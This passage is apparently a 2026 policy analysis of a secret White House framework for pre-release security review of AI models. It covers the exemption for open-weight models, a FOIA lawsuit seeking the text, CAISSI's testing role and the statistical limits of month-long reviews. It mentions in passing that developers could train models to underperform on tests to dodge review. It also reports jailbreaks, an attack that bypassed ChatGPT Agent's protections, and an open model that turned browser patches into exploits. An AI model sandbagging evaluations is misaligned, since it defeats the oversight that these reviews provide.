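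Supporters also argue that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a July post quoted by the technology site Noqta that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". Researchers can test an open model for as long as they like without its developer's permission and publish any flaws they find. A hospital can run one on its own computers to check its software, without the risk of losing access overnight as Fable 5's customers did. But attackers get the weights on the same day as researchers, and a developer that learns of a flaw can only publish a better version and hope people switch to it.

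Tech Brew thought the more important reason was competition with China, whose developers offer cheap open models. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the delivery company DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open models. Five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable federal restrictions would push more customers toward foreign models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the unpredictability made things worse but that companies mainly wanted lower prices and models they could customize. He also warned that China might stop foreigners from using its newest models, which would leave American companies with software that no longer improved.

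Officials did want American alternatives. Cairncross, the national cyber director, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", Semafor reported. In an interview quoted by Tech Brew, he said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI. However, an exemption from a voluntary review is modest help for a developer that has to pay for chips and engineers. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

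### Why the framework could not cover Chinese models

Chinese developers have little reason to join a voluntary American review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Companies join partly to stay on good terms with the US government, but a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that."

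This also limits what officials would gain by reviewing American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, saw "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so such a review would miss many of the most capable open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". That is only partly true, because Chinese developers would have avoided review even if the framework had covered American open models, and the exemption spares their American open-source rivals a delay.

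The government has other ways to act on Chinese models. According to Axios, the administration considered an order in 2025 that would have required American companies hosting them to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a license. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might sanction their makers, according to Tom's Hardware. He said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. These measures could keep American companies from using a Chinese model, but they would do little against a criminal abroad who had already downloaded it.

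### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it develops them and sells chips that companies need to run them on their own machines. Its campaign in Washington became much more visible after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and officials began to discuss restrictions.

On July 22, Fortune reported that Huang called open models like Kimi "excellent" and wanted Washington to embrace them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two days later he shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, that warned against over-restricting the technology (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter called for more computing access for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation. It also urged officials not to treat distillation (training one model on another's answers) as misappropriation in itself. Semafor's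 *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) described the letter as an attempt to prevent possible restrictions and noted that Anthropic had not signed. Noqta reports that OpenAI and Google had not signed either.

Huang went to Washington the following week. On July 28 he discussed open models with Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that he also met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump that week. On August 4 Nvidia staff took part in the White House meetings on the framework, which covered open models, according to Axios.

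These meetings make it plausible that Huang influenced the exemption, since they fell in the last days before the August 1 deadline and two of the officials he met reportedly led work on the framework together. But none of these reports says what Huang privately asked for in the framework, or that officials wrote the exemption at Nvidia's request. The officials may have decided on it earlier for other reasons. The August 4 meeting is weak evidence of influence over the wording because it came after the White House said the text was finished.

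### Two models with the same hacking ability

Suppose two American laboratories, one with a closed model and one with an open model, both plan to let outsiders use their models from October 1. The models have the same score on the classified benchmark, above the threshold. The table compares what each laboratory would do under the order and the leaked terms.

| Stage | Closed model | Open model |
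|---|---|---|
| August | The laboratory can ask whether its model is covered | The laboratory has no question to ask, because open models are outside the framework |
| September | The laboratory can give the government access for up to 30 days, with secure storage and detailed access logs | The laboratory finishes its own tests |
| Choice of first users | The laboratory and officials choose trusted partners | The laboratory decides alone |
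| October 1 | The partners receive access | Anyone can download the weights |
| October 8, after someone finds a dangerous use | The laboratory can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model | The laboratory can publish a warning and a new version, but old copies still work |

If the laboratory with the closed model takes part, selected banks and utilities can start using that model on October 1, before the public. A criminal gang can start using the open model on October 1, the same day as a bank, and can remove any safeguards.

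The open model therefore poses at least as great a cyber risk, but its developer has fewer ways to respond, and the government does not ask to see the model early. The news site Forkast made a similar objection, writing that by the time of release "the security risks are already baked into the weights".

An open-model developer could still invite the government to test its model, but companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit their models or what that would mean in practice. Commerce's testing center can also examine an open model after release, as it did with DeepSeek's, though testers would then get access no earlier than attackers.

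### How far open models trail closed ones

The example assumes equal ability, but in 2026 the best open models came out months after closed models of similar ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute put the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the same gap at six to seven months.

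The gap in general ability was shorter. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on its index, which combines many tests. That gap was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

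The lag between closed and open models is the best argument that the exemption does little harm for now. If a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability first, officials can review it and learn what open models will probably be able to do about half a year later. That lead time is much longer than the 30 days in the order. In the meantime, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws that an open one would expose.

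Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington that spring, on April 7, 2026. If open models trail by an average of six to seven months, that suggests Washington had only until about October or early November to prepare for open models as capable as Mythos Preview, though an average cannot show when any particular ability will arrive.

Defenders also lose some of that time if they are slow to install security fixes. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and GLM 5.3 could use that information even though it was not the world's most capable model.

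A rule that covers only "state-of-the-art" models can miss less advanced models that are still dangerous. An open model six months behind the leaders is not state-of-the-art, so the framework's reported definition might leave it out even without the exemption, and even if the model could break into a hospital's computer systems. For the June order, officials could set the threshold at a fixed level of hacking ability. A model that reached that level would then qualify, even if others had passed it long before.

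Officials seem to have left room to review open models later. The Daily Signal reported that they were considering adding them to the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American media, said exempt open models might face review if they made a leap in ability. But officials would need to notice the leap before release, and the framework gives them no early access to these models.

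### Companies outside the briefings

Separately, smaller developers complained that their largest competitors knew the rules and they did not. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories worried frameworks like this one would entrench "government-approved" closed models. Some people argued that exempting open models could hurt their developers, because customters might prefer a product the government had examined. Others said companies trying to catch up would benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles.

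In September, Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web article *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan also cited a coalition of advocacy groups, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* objected that the country could not win a race by "giving some competitors the rules and leaving everyone else guessing".

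Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, said the public had "no visibility" into who was helping shape the framework. That is a little overstated, because reporters had established that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google edited a draft. A White House official also told Politico that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies, according to Gioino. But Ibrahim was right that outsiders could not tell what any of the companies had asked for, or whether a smaller one had objected.

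The reply is that the framework does not cover most of these developers, because their systems are not advanced enough. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that it would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit models. If companies of that size may fall outside it, a startup with a modest model almost certainly does. The firms subject to review are then among those best equipped to handle it, and a small open-source developer can release its model without waiting for review.

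This is a good answer to the claim that the framework burdens small companies directly, but it is less convincing for a company just behind the leaders. Suppose a startup plans to release a closed model in November that is nearly as good at hacking as OpenAI's. It has not read the framework and does not know whether its model counts as state-of-the-art. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns arose later. The startup might delay its launch or pay lawyers to find out whom to ask, while a competitor that attended the briefing could plan its review months ahead.

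The reply also does not address the benefits of taking part. A startup that wants to become a trusted partner cannot prepare an application without knowing the criteria. Review may also give a developer a selling point. The administration does not publish a list of approved models, but customers could read in the news that officials had cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "allegedly voluntary and invite-only" and asked whether a laboratory that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had cleared its model. If courts treated that clearance as evidence of reasonable care, a company outside the framework would lack a defense that its larger rivals had.

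How much a government review matters to customers is uncertain. Bresnick's account suggests that price decides most purchases, which favors open models whether or not they have been reviewed. Closed competitors could gain more from a review when the work is sensitive, like the tasks DoorDash planned to keep with an American provider, because buyers may pay extra for reassurance.

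## The dispute over publishing the framework

The White House has not publicly explained why it kept the framework secret. Semafor asked on August 4 and got no reply. The closest thing to an explanation came a day earlier, when an unnamed official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Agencies do leave many unclassified documents unpublished, but that does not explain why the White House withheld this one.

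In June, officials had already told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out that month's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The case for secrecy

If the government published the threshold, developers would know how well a model could hack before the government wanted to see it. A developer that wanted to avoid review could aim just below the threshold or train its model to do badly on the tests. Foreign governments could also learn from the published threshold.

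These are good reasons to classify the benchmark, as the June order does, but they apply to the framework only if its text repeats the classified material. A description of how a company contacts the government and how long a review lasts would give an attacker little help. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that people briefed on the text said it did not even define "state-of-the-art" clearly, so either the document contains few technical secrets or those people did not see them.

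The other main argument for withholding the framework is that it would protect companies' secrets. A developer that submits an unreleased model also reveals its launch plans and perhaps the names of its customers, and it would be less willing to volunteer if it expected competitors to read any of this. But officials could publish the rules for submitting information while keeping the information itself confidential. The framework was supposed to set out how submissions would be kept confidential, and a company unsure about joining would want to read that first.

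Officials have a better case for withholding the details of how they store models, because a thief could use information about where the government keeps a model's weights and who has access to them. Officials could black out those passages and release the rest.

### The case for publication

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, compared AI with banking in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. It argued that outside auditors need to know how the government defines a violation, and that customers need to know that banks must meet strong standards. The comparison also suggests a compromise in which the government would publish the framework but keep each model's results secret, just as American bank supervisors publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

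Aya Ibrahim complained in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public could not judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Publishing the framework would not fix that, because the benchmarks would remain classified, but it would probably let outsiders see who conducts a review and whether a bad result has any consequences.

Several people described the difficulty of planning without the text in sworn statements for a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that says it works to keep American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes them at length. Griff Bohm, whose venture firm backs companies that check the safety and legal compliance of AI systems, said investors can price in a burdensome rule but not one they have no way of knowing, and that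 a startup building a testing product now has to guess what the government wants to measure. Tom Chavez, a founding partner of the startup studio super{set}, was about to finance two new AI companies. He said that in more than 25 years he had never had to make such decisions under a federal framework that outsiders could not read.

Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June export controls after losing access to Fable 5. He said he could not tell whether officials had reviewed a given model, whether its developer was taking part or whether the government might suspend the model the next day. He would learn only some of this from the framework's text. It would not list the models officials had reviewed, and Commerce suspended Fable 5 under its export rules, which the June order left in place.

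All three men have money at stake, and Bohm's companies could sell tests based on a public federal standard. But the companies that were allowed to read the framework also have money at stake.

California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 813, which would create standards on cybersecurity and on how independently a model can act. State Senator Josh Becker said the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see" and wanted to know whether the bill's standards would overlap or conflict with the federal framework.

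Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump paid close personal attention to how much companies donated to his political interests. The request offered no evidence that a donation had affected any decision about an AI model. The framework's text alone might not show whether favoritism had occurred, since officials can apply a fair rule unfairly. Outsiders would also need to know which organizations had become trusted partners, which is the information companies have the most reason to keep private.

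### Appeals from senators and advocacy groups

Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic U.S. senators (2026) wrote to six senior officials on August 3, the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. They asked nine questions and wanted answers within 30 days. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, requesting an unclassified response "with a classified annex if necessary".

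Several of the senators' questions were about decisions the June order leaves open. They asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer could fix, and a capability that created unacceptable risk. They asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they informally told a developer to change a model, and how officials recorded such demands. The senators wrote before Axios reported that the White House would not publish the framework. They were at least as concerned about June's export controls as about the new reviews, and they wanted Congress to put a public process into law.

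In a September 9 letter, 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the appeal with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Ashley Gold (2026), who first reported the letter, wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that pressure on the White House had grown since the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's release of its Astra model.

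The signers disagree about a great deal. They included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favors smaller government, and Public Citizen, which wants binding rules for AI companies. The R Street Institute and the Center for American Progress also signed, and experts at both had called the arrangement de facto licensing. They could all sign because the letter took no position on how strict the reviews should be.

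The groups conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but said it had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They did not ask for the names of the trusted partners. They also argued that Congress needed to see the administration's rules while writing its own, and sent copies of their request to the leaders of both parties in both houses.

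### The records request of August 7

Protect Democracy had already sent nearly identical FOIA requests on August 7 to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the complete framework and any records identifying the legal authority for it, the companies that had joined, or the companies that officials had considered.

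It also asked for the terms, companies and legal authority behind GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order called for and the White House launched on July 14.

An agency normally has 20 business days to answer a FOIA request. A requester whose main work is informing the public can ask for faster handling if the matter is urgent, and the agency must decide within ten days whether to grant it. On August 17 ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records". Finding the main document should not have taken long, since ONCD had hosted the meetings about it 13 days earlier, though the other records would have required a real search.

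Protect Democracy treated the reply as a denial of expedited processing and appealed. The science office told the group to send the request by another route. Treasury and Commerce did not rule on expedited processing within the ten-day deadline.

### The lawsuit and the argument from urgency

Protect Democracy sued the four agencies in the federal district court in Washington on September 1 (Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director). The nonprofit also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the judge decides the whole case. Its draft order would have required the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and, by September 30, to hand over the records or justify withholding them (Protect Democracy, 2026).

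Judges seldom grant such injunctions in FOIA cases, as Protect Democracy admitted. They have granted them when records would lose their value after a certain date, including records about the census before the count ended. Protect Democracy therefore had to show that waiting would do harm, and it made three main arguments.

Protect Democracy tied the September 30 deadline to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The act was due to expire that day unless Congress extended it. At the launch of GOLD EAGLE, a senior official had said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy argued that Congress should know how the clearinghouse worked before it voted. This was a good reason to release the GOLD EAGLE records quickly, but it had little to do with the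 framework. The Senate had also voted already to extend the act to December 11. Protect Democracy answered that December would then become the deadline.

The second argument did concern the framework. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and officials could apply the secret rules to each one, so they would make several rounds of decisions before an ordinary lawsuit ended. But a requester could say the same of almost any continuing government program, so the argument supports moving quickly but doesn't give a judge a reason to choose September 30 in particular.

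The third was that other people had to make decisions soon. The investors' decisions were hard to reverse, since nobody can reprice a funding round after it closes. Becker said records released after California's legislature adjourned could not inform its votes on Senate Bill 813. California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills on or after September 1 in an even-numbered year, so records that arrived on September 30 would have come too late for those votes. They could still have helped the state carry out whatever it had passed.

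Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) also contrasted the government's secrecy with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. On August 26, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group that studies AI risks, published their own analysis the same day. People working on fixes could compare these accounts but could not find out whether the government's reviews tested for the same kind of failure.

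The nonprofit said it was not asking for classified information and did not want the benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that the framework itself was unclassified and cited the official's August remark as evidence.

On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request from six categories of records to four. It still wanted the framework's text and the legal authority for both programs. For GOLD EAGLE it now asked only for records disclosing the terms of participation to AI companies. It also asked for documents identifying the trusted partners, and dropped its broader request for records on every company officials had invited or considered.

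### The refusal of October 30

On October 30, ONCD responded on behalf of all four agencies, saying it would release nothing. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will respond, and the agency can keep its right to withhold what it finds.

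ONCD sent a Vaughn index with its letter, listing each withheld record with a description and the legal reason for withholding it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. Before that ruling, people who sued for government records often had to argue about documents they knew nothing about. The table is based on the account of the letter and index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits and regulation.

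| Withheld records | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners (emails and one Commerce Department letter) | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This seems more likely to apply to the partners' names than to the framework, because a list of the banks and utilities with early access to a powerful model would help an attacker work out which ones lacked it.

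Exemption 3 applies when another law requires or allows secrecy. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, whose renewal Protect Democracy had wanted the records to inform. That law protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. It would clearly cover a company's report of an unrepaired flaw, but it less clearly covers procedures that officials wrote, unless the text includes material from companies.

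Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside. ONCD said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This is probably its most straightforward claim, because companies often keep their customer lists private. The claim would be weaker for any partner whose access was already public. Anthropic had named Apple, Google and other early users of Mythos Preview in April.

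Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD cited the privileges for communications with the president, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. The May draft easily fits the exemption because it was an unfinished order and, according to the index, includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, about authorities.

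The framework is harder to withhold under the privilege for deliberations, which protects drafts and advice, because an official said in August that the text was complete. Officials also showed it to companies with their own interests in the outcome, so it is difficult to call it internal. The privilege for presidential communications can cover a finished document, so the government may have a better argument under that privilege if the text went to Trump or his close advisers.

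### What the index reveals

The index is the best public evidence that a written framework exists. Until October, outsiders had only statements from officials and from people who said they had seen it. The document is dated July 31, one day before the deadline in the June order, which is consistent with the official's statement that the work was done on time. The title does not call the document a draft, but officials may have shown companies a different version on August 4 or changed it since.

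The document is also only seven pages long, which may help explain why companies found so many of their questions unanswered. Officials could have put more details in other documents, though.

On legal authority, the government cited only the draft order of May 24, which dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing and nine days before he signed the final text. If the search was thorough, none of the four agencies had a later record that set out the legal basis for the framework or GOLD EAGLE. The programs could still be lawful, since the government needs little legal authority to ask companies for voluntary help. A legal opinion may also exist elsewhere, because the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security helped design the framework and Protect Democracy did not sue either of them.

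The 28 messages show that officials put decisions about trusted partners in writing and were still doing so almost seven weeks after the August 1 deadline. The earliest message is dated June 25. The next day, OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6, and Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. The dates suggest a connection, but the index does not name the models or the laboratories.

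Bot Mutiny's account describes the partners as "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". This wording supports critics who say companies needed the government's approval in practice, whatever the June order says. But if the names came from customer lists, developers probably proposed their own customers and officials responded. The index does not show whether officials turned anyone down.

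It also does not show how many partners there were, since one email could name a single bank or a hundred companies. ONCD compiled the index in October and may have applied the term "covered model" to messages from June, before the framework existed, so the messages themselves may not use it.

Protect Democracy had asked for the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists no record of them. Officials may never have given companies written terms, or an agency outside the lawsuit may keep them.

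### Unclassified in August, classified in October

The official who spoke to Axios in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and The Next Web reported the same month that it was not classified. In October the government withheld it under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information.

Officials may have classified the document after August. The 2009 executive order on classified information lets them classify a document even after someone has requested it under FOIA, but a senior official must direct this and consider each document separately. The withheld version may instead contain classified passages that officials left out when they briefed companies. The official in August may also have been wrong.

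The briefings make it less likely that the whole text was classified from the start. Anyone who read a classified document on August 4 would normally have needed a security clearance, and no report mentions one. Officials stopped people from scanning or photographing the text, but they might have done that with any document they wanted to keep from the press.

ONCD's phrase "grave damage" does not settle the question, because it does not exactly match any of the three classification levels in the 2009 order. Those levels cover information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage".

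The August remark would be of limited help to Protect Democracy in court, because judges usually defer to officials about the harm disclosure could do, and an anonymous comment to a reporter does not declassify anything. But the government has to prove that an exemption applies, and the remark gives the nonprofit a reason to ask who classified the document and when.

The government's claim that it cannot release any part of the framework looks weaker. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret material. If the text includes ordinary instructions, such as which office a developer should contact, officials would have to explain why they could not release those instructions and black out the rest. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order a partial release. That would resemble what the 28 organizations requested in September.

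### The position in December 2026

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and the framework was still unpublished in early December. The public knew its title, date and length from the index, and anonymous sources had described its contents.

Congress may get the text before the public does. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the framework. Trump could claim executive privilege, a president's power to keep some communications confidential, and that dispute might take as long as the lawsuit. A committee that obtained the framework might also agree to read it in private.

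## Who tests the models and what the reviews can find

Publishing the framework would show outsiders how a review works, but they would still need to know who does the testing and how much the testers can find in a month. The Congressional Research Service thought the June order did not make clear what resources the technical work would need or which organizations should do it.

### The NSA and CAISSI

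On paper the NSA has the main role, because its director decides which models the June order covers. Its staff know from their own work how governments break into computers, which should help them judge whether a model's hacking skill is unusual. The agency keeps its budget and headcount secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it has assigned to the reviews. Its AI Security Center also has to work with companies on protecting data centers and advanced AI technology, under a presidential memorandum of June 5.

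CAISSI is much smaller. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million. An Associated Press account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the funding at $10 million. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, including hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.

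Officials disagree about whether the NSA or CAISI should do the testing. According to Gold, some want to route it through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Others say that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. To fix a problem, a developer needs to know exactly how the testers caused it, and that is harder to share when the methods are classified. But some tests need people with access to secrets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

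Officials without a formal role in testing can also be the first to hear about a problem. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was Amazon's point of contact when it raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. The Congressional Research Service quotes them as promising access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". Access after release makes these agreements better in one respect than the June order, whose review window closes when the first partners receive the model. But the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results.

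Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies. Meta was not among them. Axios reported that the renegotiated versions of the two older agreements reflect Trump's AI action plan and the commerce secretary's directives.

CAISI deleted the announcement of the May agreements from its website a few days after posting it. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI not to communicate with the public or meet with other agencies.

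CAISI seems to have kept testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration, according to two sources who spoke to the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and judges that its evaluations had little influence on what happened.

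In 2025, with OpenAI's cooperation, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own post. Flaws in a product's code are relatively easy to fix, but if testers find that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer cannot remove that ability in a day.

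### CAISSI's independence

CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then changed its mind during onboarding. The department appointed Chris Fall instead. Fall resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) gives no reason. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

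On September 29 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Two weeks later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, including a senior Commerce official's statement that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage CAISSI.

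On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worried that the administration might politicize decisions on matters such as bioweapons, or alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money.

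ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, the White House said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks.

CAISSI was never independent of the president. Its previous boss, Lutnick, is a cabinet member who signed the June export controls against Anthropic. The new arrangement creates a narrower problem if the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross lead also direct the testers. Those offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June, so the same officials would negotiate with a company over a release and manage the people whose results should inform that negotiation. Nobody has shown that these officials changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect this while CAISSI's reports stay unpublished.

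Congress could give CAISSI a firmer position by writing it into law. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4 would do this, according to the law firm Mintz, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

### Reviews since August

The administration has not published any findings or a list of the models it has reviewed since August 1. The withheld messages about trusted partners show only that officials were still working with developers on early access in mid-September. For other information, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose.

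On September 3, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, its own account of the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and bases this partly on "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". That shows outsiders helped to change the safeguards, but external testers can be private firms or governments.

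OpenAI also described a change that responds more directly to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's own staff may now use a model like Astra only after an alignment evaluation, which can block that use. The evaluation takes place much earlier than the review in the June order, which officials prefer to carry out on a nearly finished model.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it promised to work more closely with the US government on testing before release. In September it declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which concerned British officials, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). American officials may still have examined that model. But Anthropic has supported government testing more openly than most developers, and its refusal shows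 how easily a government tester can lose access when testing is voluntary.

Google's best-known disclosure, that it gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, dates from July. The clearest examples of government testers or officials getting a product changed also predate the framework: the repair of ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and the changes to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July. For models released since August, the administration has not announced how long any review took or what it changed.

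In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, according to ABC News.

### What testers can miss in a month

A 30-day review may be too short, but longer reviews also miss problems. Weeks of testing before Fable 5's launch did not prevent the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found soon afterward.

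Rare behavior is especially hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks, testers who run 300 such tasks have about a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the 300th power). Over a million customer tasks, it would happen about 1,000 times. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. OpenAI acknowledged this limit on September 9, when it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

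Tests of ability have an advantage here, because a single success proves that a model can do something. If the model breaks into a practice network once in 300 attempts, the NSA knows it has the skill. A low score is harder to interpret, since an attacker with more time or better tools might get better results from the same model.

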